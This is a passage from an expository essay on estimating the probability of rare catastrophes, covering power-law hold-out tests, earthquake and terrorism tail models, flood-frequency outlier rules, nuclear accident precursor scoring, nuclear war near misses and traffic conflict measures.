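An analyst can test extrapolation by hiding the largest events and trying to predict them:

1. Choose a cut, and set aside every event above it.
2. Fit the law to the events between the threshold and the cut.
3. Predict how many events lie above the cut, and how large they are.
4. Compare the prediction with the hidden events, allowing for chance in both the fit and the count.
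5. Repeat with other cuts.

The fit in step 2 has to allow for the missing top. In the invented record, the plain Hill estimator applied to events between 10 and 100 deaths would give α = 1.34 instead of 1, because it would treat the hidden events as events that never happened. A likelihood for a power law truncated at the cut avoids this. If n events lie between the threshold u and the cut c, the predicted number above the cut is

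n × r/(1 − r), where r = (c/u)^(−α)

With a cut of 1,000 deaths, r is 0.01 and n is 990, so the prediction is 10 events.

| Cut (deaths) | Events below the cut | Predicted above it | 95% range | Chance of noticing if the true average were double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 68 to 137 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 4 to 18 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 999 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 2% |

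The analyst should check the sizes of the events above the cut as well as their number, because a change in the law that begins exactly at the cut would alter their sizes but leave their number as predicted. If the same law holds above the cut, with α = 1, about half of the ten events above 1,000 deaths should exceed 2,000, and about one should exceed 10,000.

The test covers only the range of event sizes already observed. A pass at a cut of 1,000 deaths supports extrapolating by a factor of about ten, to 10,000 deaths, but not by the further factor of a hundred needed to reach a million. Passes at several cuts are not separate successes, because the same few large events appear in all of them. A failure is more informative than a pass, because if the law breaks down within the record, there is little reason to trust it for larger events.

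### Earthquakes on a single fault

Seismologists have argued for decades about whether the Gutenberg–Richter law, which works well for large regions, also holds for individual faults. According to the rival characteristic-earthquake model, a fault tends to break along its full length in earthquakes of similar size. These large earthquakes happen more often than you would predict from the fault's small ones.

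Steven Wesnousky compared the two models in *The Gutenberg-Richter or Characteristic Earthquake Distribution, Which Is It?* (1994), using five major faults in southern California. Instruments had recorded the small and moderate earthquakes from 1944 to 1992, but that period was too short to measure the rate of large ones, so he estimated it from geological evidence of past ruptures and each fault's slip rate. This is close to a hold-out test because the data on large earthquakes came from a separate source.

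Four of the faults, including the San Andreas, fitted the characteristic model, while the San Jacinto fault fitted Gutenberg–Richter. But when Wesnousky divided the San Jacinto into segments, each one seemed to fit the characteristic model, so the power law for the whole fault may have come from combining segments that did not follow one. This is a serious problem for anyone who pools different kinds of accident, because a power law for the total doesn't show that any one source of accidents can produce the full range of sizes.

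Wesnousky acknowledged that five decades of recordings could not rule out Gutenberg–Richter over a full earthquake cycle, which can last centuries. Page and Felzer examined this possibility in *Southern San Andreas Fault Seismicity Is Consistent with the Gutenberg–Richter Magnitude–Frequency Distribution* (2015). Large earthquakes set off many smaller ones, and that part of the fault has had no earthquake of magnitude 7 or more since 1857, so the instruments may have recorded an unusually quiet period. Page and Felzer found that other faults have shown changes in activity as large as this explanation requires. A hold-out test that takes its small events from one period and its large ones from another can therefore fail even if one law is correct.

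The magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, revived the argument in March 2011. Official forecasts had divided the plate boundary into segments and expected earthquakes of roughly magnitude 7 to 8. Kagan and Jackson argued in *Tohoku Earthquake: A Surprise?* (2013) that a magnitude 9 should not have been a surprise. If b = 1 and the law holds up to magnitude 9, a region that has a magnitude 7 earthquake every four years should have a magnitude 9 about every 400 years.

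It seems that small earthquakes indicated how often a magnitude 9 would occur if one was possible, but that the evidence it was possible had to come from elsewhere. Kagan and Jackson judged the earthquake record too short to give a reliable maximum size, so they inferred a maximum of about 9.0 to 9.7 from the rate at which the plates converge. A defender of characteristic earthquakes can also reply that the forecasters divided the fault into the wrong segments, and that sand left by a tsunami in the year 869 was a more specific warning.

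### The September 11 attack

Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attack from the data before fitting, as a hold-out test with one event. Their range of 11–35% came mostly from the choice of tail model. Besides the power law, they fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve, and a stretched exponential, whose tail falls roughly as e^(−λx^β) with β below 1. Both eventually fall faster than any power law but can follow one closely over the range of the data, and statistical tests could not distinguish the three.

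Reich and Porter refitted the same record with a generalised Pareto distribution at several thresholds, and got much lower answers.

| Tail model | Threshold (deaths) | Chance of an attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Fitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | chosen anew in each resample | 35% | 18–67% | Clauset and Woodard |
| Power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% | Clauset and Woodard |
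| Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% | Clauset and Woodard |
| Log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% | Clauset and Woodard |
| Generalised Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3–18% | Reich and Porter |
| Generalised Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0–7% | Reich and Porter |
| Generalised Pareto | 100 | about 0% | 0–0.2% | Reich and Porter |

As the threshold rose from 10 to 100, ξ fell from 0.56 to −0.03, so the heavy tail disappeared. Reich and Porter recommend the higher threshold as the conservative way to reduce bias. They also object to the lower threshold on non-statistical grounds, asking, "Are there really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11?"

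In their *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answer that flexible curves tend to overfit when a high threshold leaves few events. They give the power law some priority because it was the only tail model with published mechanisms for the frequency of large attacks. This argument is reasonable, though they admit that nobody had established which mechanism, if any, was correct.

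The intervals don't settle the dispute either. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in another *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, simulated 1,000 data sets in each of six set-ups and applied Clauset and Woodard's procedure. In four set-ups, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true chance of a catastrophe about 90% of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of these two, the true distribution was generalised Pareto and the procedure chose its own threshold. It tended to set the threshold too low and therefore fit too heavy a tail.

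However, the estimate of almost zero is based on 33 attacks, and September 11, which it almost rules out, did happen. Either September 11 came from a different process, or the 33 attacks were a poor guide to the probability of very large attacks. In both cases the estimate would have badly misled a planner, so a threshold chosen conservatively to limit bias can still lead to an underestimate of the risk.

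Clauset and Woodard's own checks also show that one power law does not fit deadly attacks of every size. If their law held down to one death, 4.0% of deadly attacks would kill at least ten people, but 7.5% did. Applying the law from one death upwards gives an 18% chance of an attack as large as September 11, while the same simple calculation starting at ten deaths gives 32%. The gap is larger in economically developed countries, where the frequency of attacks falls more slowly above ten deaths than below. Fitting all deadly attacks in those countries gives a 3% chance, and fitting only those that killed at least ten people gives 22.5%.

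Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack that large in 2012–2021. Assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they estimated it at 19–46% across three models. A decade without one would have been only weak evidence against the models, which gave that outcome a probability of 54–81%.

### Wars, famines and epidemics

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, looked for a single law across much larger disasters. He compiled 85 historical catastrophes from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and measured severity as the share of the world's population killed. For disasters lasting less than a decade, he found that frequency was roughly proportional to 1/severity above a 1% loss, a tail exponent of 1. Losses of at least 1% occurred about 0.02 times a year, or twice a century. Under this law, losses of at least 10% would occur about 0.002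 times a year.

The law fails for losses below 1%. Losses of at least 0.1% should be ten times as frequent as losses of at least 1%, or 0.2 a year, but the recorded frequency was only 0.08. This gives an exponent of about 0.6 between 0.1% and 1%. Extrapolating from that range alone would have put losses of at least 10% at about 0.005 a year, two and a half times Steinhardt's figure.

Steinhardt's two explanations are that the true distribution may be log-normal and that the lists may omit many smaller disasters. Missing records seem likely to be at least part of the explanation, because the number of listed catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. If missing records explain everything, the exponent of 1 could also hold for losses below 1%. If the distribution is log-normal, frequency will fall faster than 1/severity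 among the largest disasters. Eleven events since 1500 reached a 1% loss, which is too few to tell whether it does.

### Keeping small floods out of the upper tail

*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), known as Bulletin 17C, gives American flood engineers a formal rule for small events that might distort an estimate of large ones. Its method fits a curve, the log-Pearson Type III distribution, to the highest flow of each year. The fit depends on the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the logarithms of these flows, so unlike peaks over threshold it uses every year, including years without a real flood.

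Fitting a curve to the logarithms of yearly peak flows causes trouble in dry regions. Orestimba Creek in California has an 82-year record, and in 12 of those years the highest flow was zero, which has no finite logarithm. A few very small flows can also make the skewness negative, which gives the fitted curve an upper limit, even though near-dry years don't show how large a flood could be. Engineers care about flows of 4,000 to 15,000 cubic feet a second on this creek, and the guidelines set aside the sizes of flows below 782.

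They identify such years with the Multiple Grubbs–Beck Test. The analyst ranks the logarithms and takes each low value in turn. The gap between that value and the mean of all the larger ones, divided by their standard deviation, shows how unusual it is. The test then gives the probability that a value of that rank would be so low if the logarithms followed a bell curve. The analyst makes two passes:

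- Working down from the median, the first value with a probability below 0.5% is an outlier, and so is everything beneath it.
- Working up from the smallest value, each is an outlier until one has a probability above 10%.

The test uses the count from whichever pass finds more outliers. An older version compared the lowest values with the mean and standard deviation of the whole record. Several low years together could therefore inflate the standard deviation so much that none of them looked unusual.

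The analyst keeps the low outliers in the record as years in which the flow was below a certain level. They still count towards how often large floods occur, but their exact sizes no longer affect the curve. England and colleagues justify this by arguing that the highest flow in a dry year may depend on how much water evaporates or soaks into the river bed, which has little to do with the storm behind a great flood. The rule applies only to low outliers, and the guidelines require analysts to keep every extraordinarily large flood.

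Accident analysts could adopt the same principle, and count minor events towards frequency without letting their sizes determine the shape of the upper tail. The test itself would work less well for accidents, because it examines only the lower half of the data and looks for values that stand apart from the rest. In the invented record, events with 10 to 100 deaths make up 90% of the total and do not stand apart, so the test would not remove them even if the largest events followed another law. Bulletin 17C also lets analysts set the cutoff from their knowledge of the river, provided that they document their reasons. For accidents, analysts will probably have to set it mainly from their knowledge of the causes.

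### Extending the law to human extinction

Some analysts extend a power law to events that would kill everyone. In the invented example, the rate of events with at least 8 billion deaths would be 25 × (8,000,000,000/10)^(−1), or about 0.00000003 a year.

Those who argue for a cutoff think that even this is too high. Under a power law, the step from 8 to 16 billion deaths is as likely as the step from 4 to 8 billion, even though the first is impossible. The curve must reach zero at the total population, and it is more natural for it to bend gradually than to stop abruptly. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and the last survivors of a war or famine tend to be the hardest to reach. Human history is also evidence against a straight extension. Steinhardt's 1/severity law, continued from a 10% loss to a 100% loss, would give 0.0002 extinctions a year, or about 60 over the 300,000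 years that humans have existed. The fact that none has happened is somewhat weaker evidence because only survivors can observe it. On this view, a plain power law gives an upper limit on the risk.

Critics reply that this limit holds only if the model is right, and that doubt about the model matters more than the cutoff. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident in the power law and its rate of 0.00000003 a year, and gives a 1% chance to another process that would cause extinction at a rate of 0.0001 a year. The weighted average is about 0.000001 a year, more than 30 times the power-law figure, and 97% of it comes from the model the analyst considers unlikely. Bending the power law downwards could reduce only the remaining 3%. Uncertainty about α also raises the average, because an α of 0.9 raises the rate by far more than an α of 1.1 lowers it.

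The critics can also object that the world's population limits deaths to 8 billion but doesn't limit the energy of an asteroid impact. If impact energies follow a power law beyond the level needed to kill everyone, every larger impact also causes extinction, so the finite population does not reduce the risk.

Supporters and critics of applying a power law disagree most clearly about advanced AI. Power laws fitted to deaths in wars have an average tail exponent of about 1.6, so a tenfold increase in deaths makes an event about 40 times rarer. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at 6%. Under the same law, the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity would be 239%, which is impossible. Supporters conclude that 6% is far too high, while critics conclude that the law does not apply, because a superintelligent system might kill either nobody or everybody,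 with intermediate death tolls unlikely.

The critics have the stronger argument about method, because a record of wars cannot rule out a process that has never operated. But the calculation that supports them depends on the 1% and the 0.0001. Neither number comes from the record of smaller events, so an analyst who accepts the critics' argument has to defend both on other grounds.

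## Counting accidents that stopped partway

Nuclear engineers have thousands of reports of pumps that failed to start and plants that lost power, but no record of small meltdowns to extrapolate from. They know fairly well what else would have had to go wrong in these incidents for the fuel to melt. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such reports to estimate the risk of core damage, which is overheating severe enough to damage a reactor's fuel. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) credits the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme with pioneering the method. A committee that reviewed an early study of reactor risk had asked for something like this programme in 1978, and the NRC set it up a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

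### From an event report to a probability

The programme scores each event by its conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the core, given that it got as far as it did. The work goes in this order:

1. Collect the reports that plants must by law send to the NRC when a safety function fails or degrades.
2. Screen out those that could not plausibly matter to the core.
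3. Place each remaining event on an event tree for the plant.
4. Give every safeguard that worked its usual probability of failing. Treat the failures that happened as certain, unless the crew could have repaired them in time. In that case, as *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains, the analyst uses the probability that the repair would not have succeeded.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage, and add up the paths.
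6. Add the scores of all the events, and divide by the number of reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. If the other generator fails one time in 50, and the crew then fail to restore power soon enough one time in 10, the event scores 1/50 × 1/10, or 0.002.

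Many reports describe broken equipment that nobody happened to need. The analyst then has to include the probability that the plant would have needed it. If the generator was out of order for three months, and the plant loses its grid connection once in 25 years, the chance of a loss in that window is 0.01 and the score is 0.01 × 0.002, or 0.00002. (Strictly, the NRC subtracts the risk that the plant would have run with the generator working.)

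The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* counts an event with broken equipment as a precursor if it scores at least 0.000001, or one in a million. A score of 0.0001 makes a precursor "important" and 0.001 makes it "significant". For events that disturb a running plant, such as a loss of power, the threshold is the larger of one in a million and the plant's own score for one standard upset with all the safety equipment working. This makes the threshold higher at many plants, because routine shutdowns would otherwise dominate the list. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The event scored 0.000006 but was not a precursor because the plant's threshold was 0.000018.

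The NRC publishes the results every year, most recently in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (June 2026). In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) screened out 141 of 165 reports and analysed the other 24. Nine events were precursors, and an inspection finding supplied a tenth. Duration mattered a great deal in deciding what qualified. At Watts Bar, an operator closed the wrong valve while the twin cooling system was out for maintenance. The plant lost that function completely, but only for four minutes, and the event did not qualify as a precursor. An event at Catawba did qualify, in which a faulty controller on a ventilation fan affected one diesel generator for 274 days.

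### What one event can do to the total

Suppose a fleet has run for 500 reactor-years without core damage, and its precursors are one event with a score of 0.01, three with 0.001 and twenty with 0.0001. The scores add up to 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.002 = 0.015. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00003 per reactor-year, or one accident in about 33,000 reactor-years.

The empty record alone would have been consistent with any rate up to 3/500, or 0.006, which is 200 times higher. The improvement comes from the event tree, which adds outside knowledge that the count of Concorde's tyre bursts lacked.

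Two thirds of the estimate comes from a single event. The rate falls to 0.000012 if another analyst scores that event at 0.001, and rises to 0.0002 if another scores it at 0.1. The estimate also depends on chance, since a fleet that had one such event in 500 reactor-years could easily have had none, or four. The twenty smallest precursors make up most of the list but only 13% of the total, so analyzing them carefully changes the estimate very little.

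The real data are just as uneven. Hunter counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter finds no significant trend in that total and concludes that the industry's safety programmes are working. That conclusion seems a bit generous, because a total that depends on two events in ten years could double without any test detecting the change.

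Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the programme has kept changing its rules. In 1987 it listed 63 precursors, but 30 of them scored below one in a million, and the programme has since stopped counting such events. Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the reports for this reason. The mix of scores has changed too. According to the NRC (1998), about a quarter of precursors in the preceding ten years scored above 0.0001, compared with two out of 74 in the latest decade. Safer plants or better models could explain the difference.

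### Counting the same accident twice

Adding up the scores has a flaw that is easiest to see with two safety systems. Suppose an initiating event, such as a loss of power, occurs λ times per reactor-year, the systems fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the core melts only if both fail. The true accident rate is then λp₁p₂.

Now score the partial failures. System 1 fails alone at a rate of λp₁(1 − p₂), and each such event scores p₂, the probability that the other system would also have failed. System 2 fails alone at a rate of λp₂(1 − p₁), and each of those scores p₁. The total is

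λp₁p₂ × (2 − p₁ − p₂)

which is about 2λp₁p₂ when both probabilities are small, or twice the true rate. The same accident can come about through either failure, and the sum counts both approaches in full.

For example, if there are 500 initiating events with p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, on average 0.1 of them will end in an accident. The analyst will see about five failures of system 1, each scoring 0.02, and about ten failures of system 2, each scoring 0.01. Each group adds 0.1, so the sum is 0.2.

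The overestimate grows if the analyst also scores real accidents at 1, which adds another λp₁p₂ on average. Initiating events in which both systems worked would add almost as much again if the programme kept them, bringing the total to nearly four times the true rate. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) raises a related objection to the score of 1 that the NRC gave Three Mile Island. The relief valve could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage.

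The solution is to count every accident from the same stage. The analyst could assign every initiating event the value p₁p₂, whatever happened next, which gives 500 × 0.0002 = 0.1. Alternatively, the analyst could count only failures of system 1, whether or not system 2 then worked, and multiply by p₂, which also gives 0.1. Both methods are right on average, but they need good estimates of the probabilities from other sources and make less use of what happened in each event.

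Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson each proposed an alternative estimator. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, compared all three with the simple sum to find out how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice. The comparison used the NRC's precursors for 1990–1993 and was done by reactor class. It can show how much the estimators differ, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true rate. The study acknowledges that the argument that the simple sum is biased is purely theoretical.

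The algebra depends on the systems failing independently, and that assumption may cause a larger error than double counting. If a shared fault, such as a flooded room, disables both systems in one initiating event out of 1,000, then 500 initiating events will produce about 0.5 accidents. An analyst who scores the single failures as before still gets about 0.2, which is too low by more than half, and correcting for double counting would lower it further.

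### The dispute over the first study

The programme's first study, by Joseph Minarick and C. A. Kukielka, covered 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. They estimated 0.0017 to 0.0045 cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, which would mean one every two to six years with 100 reactors. The study started a dispute that was never fully settled. In 1982, Novak sent its summary to a licensing board in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, warning that it put the probability of accidents much higher than past studies had.

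The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), replied within months that the estimate was thirty times too high. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an internal NRC memorandum, sets out its reasons:

- The event trees were too general and did not reflect the equipment that plants really had.
- The study gave operators too little credit for improvising.
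- Some of the precursors were not relevant.
- Plants had made repairs since Three Mile Island and other accidents, which would lower the rate.

INPO also counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982. This lowers the rate simply by enlarging the denominator, and it is hard to defend.

The complaint about equipment was stronger. The clearest case is a fire in March 1975 that burned through control cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, lay the two sets of judgements side by side. (The reviewers worked for the company that had done much of the study, so "independent" is a little generous.)

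| Judgement about the Browns Ferry fire | First study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing high-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Probability of failing to lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Probability of losing low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of core damage | 0.39 | below 0.004 |

Most of the hundredfold gap comes from the first row. The fire disabled the main high-pressure systems, so the study treated that function as lost. But a smaller pump, which normally serves the control rods, ran throughout the fire and delivered about 100 gallons of water a minute. Basin and colleagues cite a calculation that about 218 gallons a minute, 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered. The operators could have got about 225 by opening one valve, but didn't. INPO's analysts gave credit for the pump and for repairs in progress. Whether they were right depends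 on whether the crew would have thought to open the valve if things had got worse, which can't be determined from a count of pump failures.

The rest of the gap also comes largely from judgement. The study assumed a 90% chance of repair for a fault that the crew could easily fix from the control room, and 50% for one they had to fix at the machine. It estimated the failure probability of one backup cooling system from only eight events. INPO put that probability about five times lower.

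The NRC's contractors cut their estimate by a little under a quarter, to between 0.0013 and 0.0035. Minogue defended the study's ranking of events but called the overall rate its least reliable result, because estimates depend more on extrapolation the further they go along the event tree. By then, the estimates in published risk studies of individual plants averaged about 0.0003. Minogue thought the two figures were "not inconsistent" if Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant were left out, assuming that repairs had dealt with them.

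The scores in Basin and colleagues' review support that. The 52 most serious precursors add up to about 1.94, or 0.0045 per reactor-year over the study's 432 reactor-years. Three Mile Island contributes 1.0, Browns Ferry 0.39 and Rancho Seco 0.25. The other 49 add up to about 0.3, or 0.0007 per reactor-year, which is roughly double the average from the plant studies.

Much of the dispute was therefore about which rate to estimate. Minarick and Kukielka described the reactors of the 1970s, while INPO allowed for later repairs, which is reasonable when forecasting future risk but not when estimating past risk. Even so, repairs don't explain the whole factor of thirty between the two estimates. Novak expected the changes ordered by the NRC to address about 85% of the risk, and removing all of that would divide the estimate by only about seven.

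### Precursor estimates and real accidents

One accident in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year, well within the study's range. This agreement is only weak evidence for the study's estimate, because Three Mile Island itself accounts for about half of it.

A fairer check leaves that accident's own score out of the total. The study's scores for the other 51 serious precursors add up to about 0.94, so an analyst using them would have expected about one accident in the period. INPO's scores for the same events add up to at most 0.03, although INPO did not rescore four of them. The actual outcome, one accident, is roughly twelve times as probable with the study's total as with INPO's. This is modest evidence for the study. Both groups chose their scores after the accident, and the study's analysts may have scored other events more harshly because of it.

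The programme's estimate fell to 0.00016 per reactor-year for 1980–81. Wheatley and colleagues applied the method to a longer period and found that the American rate fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. They think it is now below 0.0001, and perhaps as low as 0.00001 at the best plants.

Worldwide experience looks less reassuring. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of 0.00033 per reactor-year, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.001. If the true rate were 0.00001, the expected number would be about 0.15. Even if Fukushima counts as one accident, because one tsunami caused all three, the chance of three or more accidents at that rate would be about 1 in 2,000.

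The worldwide record therefore rules out 0.00001 as an average for all reactors to date, but it doesn't rule it out for the best modern ones. Japan is a harder case for the method. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the rate for Japan, South Korea and India would be close to the American one without a few Japanese events, chiefly earthquakes and the 2011 tsunami. An analyst who added up precursors in 2006 would probably have seen nothing unusual there. (Their scores outside the United States are also rough, since they converted them from an international severity scale.)

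Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996) reviewed the programme's methods in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*. They judged the programme useful but asked for more care in interpreting its results. That seems right, since the method is good for identifying which of last year's events deserve an operator's attention, but its estimate of the overall rate is probably accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

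### Sharing information between oil wells

Analysts can also use precursors in a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior (a range of values that seem plausible beforehand) and updates it with data. *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability* (Lewis, 1984) split the probability of a meltdown into the probability of a precursor and the probability that the rest of the system would then fail. It took its prior from an earlier reactor study and updated it with the precursor count. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) later developed a Bayesian estimate for the programme itself.

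A hierarchical model estimates the prior from a whole group of plants, companies or regions. This helps when members of the group differ but each has little data. For example, Basin and colleagues cite an NRC review in which the estimated reliability of one backup cooling system varied by up to a factor of 100 between nuclear plants. A single industry average would hide such differences, and separate estimates for each plant would rest on almost no events.

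These models suit offshore drilling, where blowouts are rare but the events that usually precede them are common enough to count. A blowout is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well. It usually begins with a kick, in which fluid from the rock enters the well. Crews stop nearly all kicks by pumping in heavier mud and closing valves. In 2014, Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan applied a hierarchical model to blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico, combining data on accidents and near accidents.

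An invented region shows how the sharing works. Its companies average 5 kicks per 100 wells, and they are similar enough that the group's record is worth about 100 wells of any one company's own experience. With the usual prior for a rate (a gamma distribution), the estimate for a company with k kicks in n wells is

(5 + k)/(100 + n)

A company with 2 kicks in 100 wells gets an estimate of 7/200, or 0.035 kicks per well, between its own rate of 0.02 and the group's 0.05. A newcomer with no kicks in 10 wells gets 5/110, or 0.045, instead of zero, which would make it look too safe.

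The analyst handles the next step in the same way. If 1% of kicks in the region become blowouts, and the group's record is given the weight of 100 kicks, then the company with 2 kicks and no blowouts has an estimated 1/102, or 0.0098, blowouts per kick. Multiplying this by its 0.035 kicks per well gives a blowout rate of about 1 per 2,900 wells. This method also avoids the double counting described above, because it counts each kick once at each step the kick reached.

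But the company's two safely handled kicks lowered the second probability only from 0.0100 to 0.0098. The estimate for the final step to disaster still depends almost entirely on the group's data, so a company with unusually bad blowout preventers would look nearly average until one failed.

### Near misses with nuclear war

Some people have tried the same calculation for nuclear war, using well-known events. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

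Analysts have no agreed event tree connecting such events to a war. They also can't test how often a president who sees a false alarm would launch, the way engineers can test a diesel generator hundreds of times, so each analyst has to assign their own probability of escalation.

Martin Hellman's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) estimates the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war by counting crises that stopped short of it and openly assigning probabilities to the remaining steps. Hellman assumed one crisis like Cuba in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10–50%, and the chance that this use grows into full-scale war also at 10–50%. Multiplying the three gives 0.0002 to 0.005 a year. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the two assigned probabilities, since the crisis rate is a single number.

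Even people who helped manage the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 disagreed widely about the risk of war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later suggested about one in 100.

A longer list of incidents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an analyst finds 20 serious alarms and crises in 80 years and assumes each was equally likely to escalate.

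| Assigned chance of war per incident | Estimated wars per year | Chance of getting through all 20 without war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.025 | 12% |

The estimated risk is proportional to the chance assigned to a near miss becoming a catastrophe. Eighty years without nuclear war is some evidence against a chance of 10%, but it barely helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

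The analyst might try to avoid this problem by estimating the probability from the data. With a prior that treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 20 incidents without a war give an average probability of war of 1/22 per incident, and hence 20/22 ÷ 80, or 0.011 wars a year. If historians then found 20 more incidents in an archive, the estimate would be 40/42 ÷ 80, or 0.012. Doubling the number of incidents barely changes the estimate, because each additional incident without a war also lowers the estimated probability that an incident leads to war. The estimate stays close to one war per 80 years, which comes from the prior and the length of the peace.

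Campaigners who treat every newly declassified alarm as raising the risk are assuming that the chance that an alarm escalates stays fixed. Others treat the same alarms as proof that the safeguards work, which assumes that the frequency of alarms was already known. Either side could be right about a particular incident if its details show how many safeguards were left.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used the more detailed method in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They combined the rate of false alarms, the probability of a crisis between the two countries, and the probability that leaders would launch in response to an alarm. Separating these steps makes it easier to see where people disagree and lets an analyst use real counts for the early steps.

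Routine false alarms are poor evidence of the risk of war. Suppose one serious false alarm occurs each year and the countries are in crisis 1% of the time. If leaders would launch on one alarm in 100,000 in calm times and one in 100 during a crisis, calm alarms contribute about 0.00001 wars a year and crisis alarms contribute 0.0001. Crisis alarms then account for about 90% of the risk but only 1% of the alarms, so decades of records might not include one.

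Defenders of these estimates say that governments have to make decisions about nuclear weapons anyway, and that a stated probability is easier to criticise than an unstated one. This is a fair reason to do the calculation and to use the model to compare remedies, such as whether halving false alarms would help more than giving leaders another ten minutes to decide. It is a much weaker reason to trust the yearly rate, which will be about as accurate as the guess about the last step.

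## Measuring how close an event came to disaster

The nuclear war estimates depended on a guess about the last step because no scale measures how close each false alarm came to a launch. Road traffic, like aviation, has such a scale. In traffic, it is the time between two cars crossing the same spot, which is zero in a collision.

To estimate how often accidents will happen from how close events came to one, an analyst needs a score that every event has, that rises with the danger, and that reaches a known value when an accident happens. The analyst fits a tail distribution to the highest scores and uses it to estimate how often scores will pass the accident value. This doesn't require an observed accident or a guessed probability. It is the same peaks-over-threshold method used for deaths, applied to closeness instead.

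### From near collisions to collisions

Traffic engineers mostly use two scores. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and course. Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, reaching it. Shorter times mean more danger, so engineers negate them to give the most dangerous events the highest scores. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), for example, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to negated times to collision and counts any value of zero or above as a crash.

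Suppose a camera films a junction for 100 hours and records 200 gaps shorter than 2 seconds, which average 1.8 seconds. If the tail is exponential (ξ = 0), σ is the average shortfall of 0.2 seconds, and the chance that one of these gaps is zero or less is e^(−2/0.2), or 0.000045. Multiplying by 200 gives 0.009 collisions per 100 hours. Over 4,000 hours of daylight a year, that is about one daytime collision every three years.

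The answer depends heavily on the shape of the tail, as the same example shows if σ stays at 0.2 and ξ changes.

| ξ | Chance that a gap under 2 seconds is a collision | Collisions in 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.000045 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.00098 | 8 |

With 200 gaps, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so it would be hard to tell these three cases apart. In the first case, the fitted curve ends exactly at a gap of zero, which would make a collision impossible.

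The traffic conflict technique, an older approach, estimates accidents by counting near collisions and multiplying by a fixed ratio of accidents to near collisions. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists the advantages of instead scoring how close each event came to a collision and fitting a distribution to the tail of those scores. Engineers then need neither a fixed ratio nor accident records, and the score defines exactly which events count. But they have to assume that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

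### Twelve junctions in Indiana

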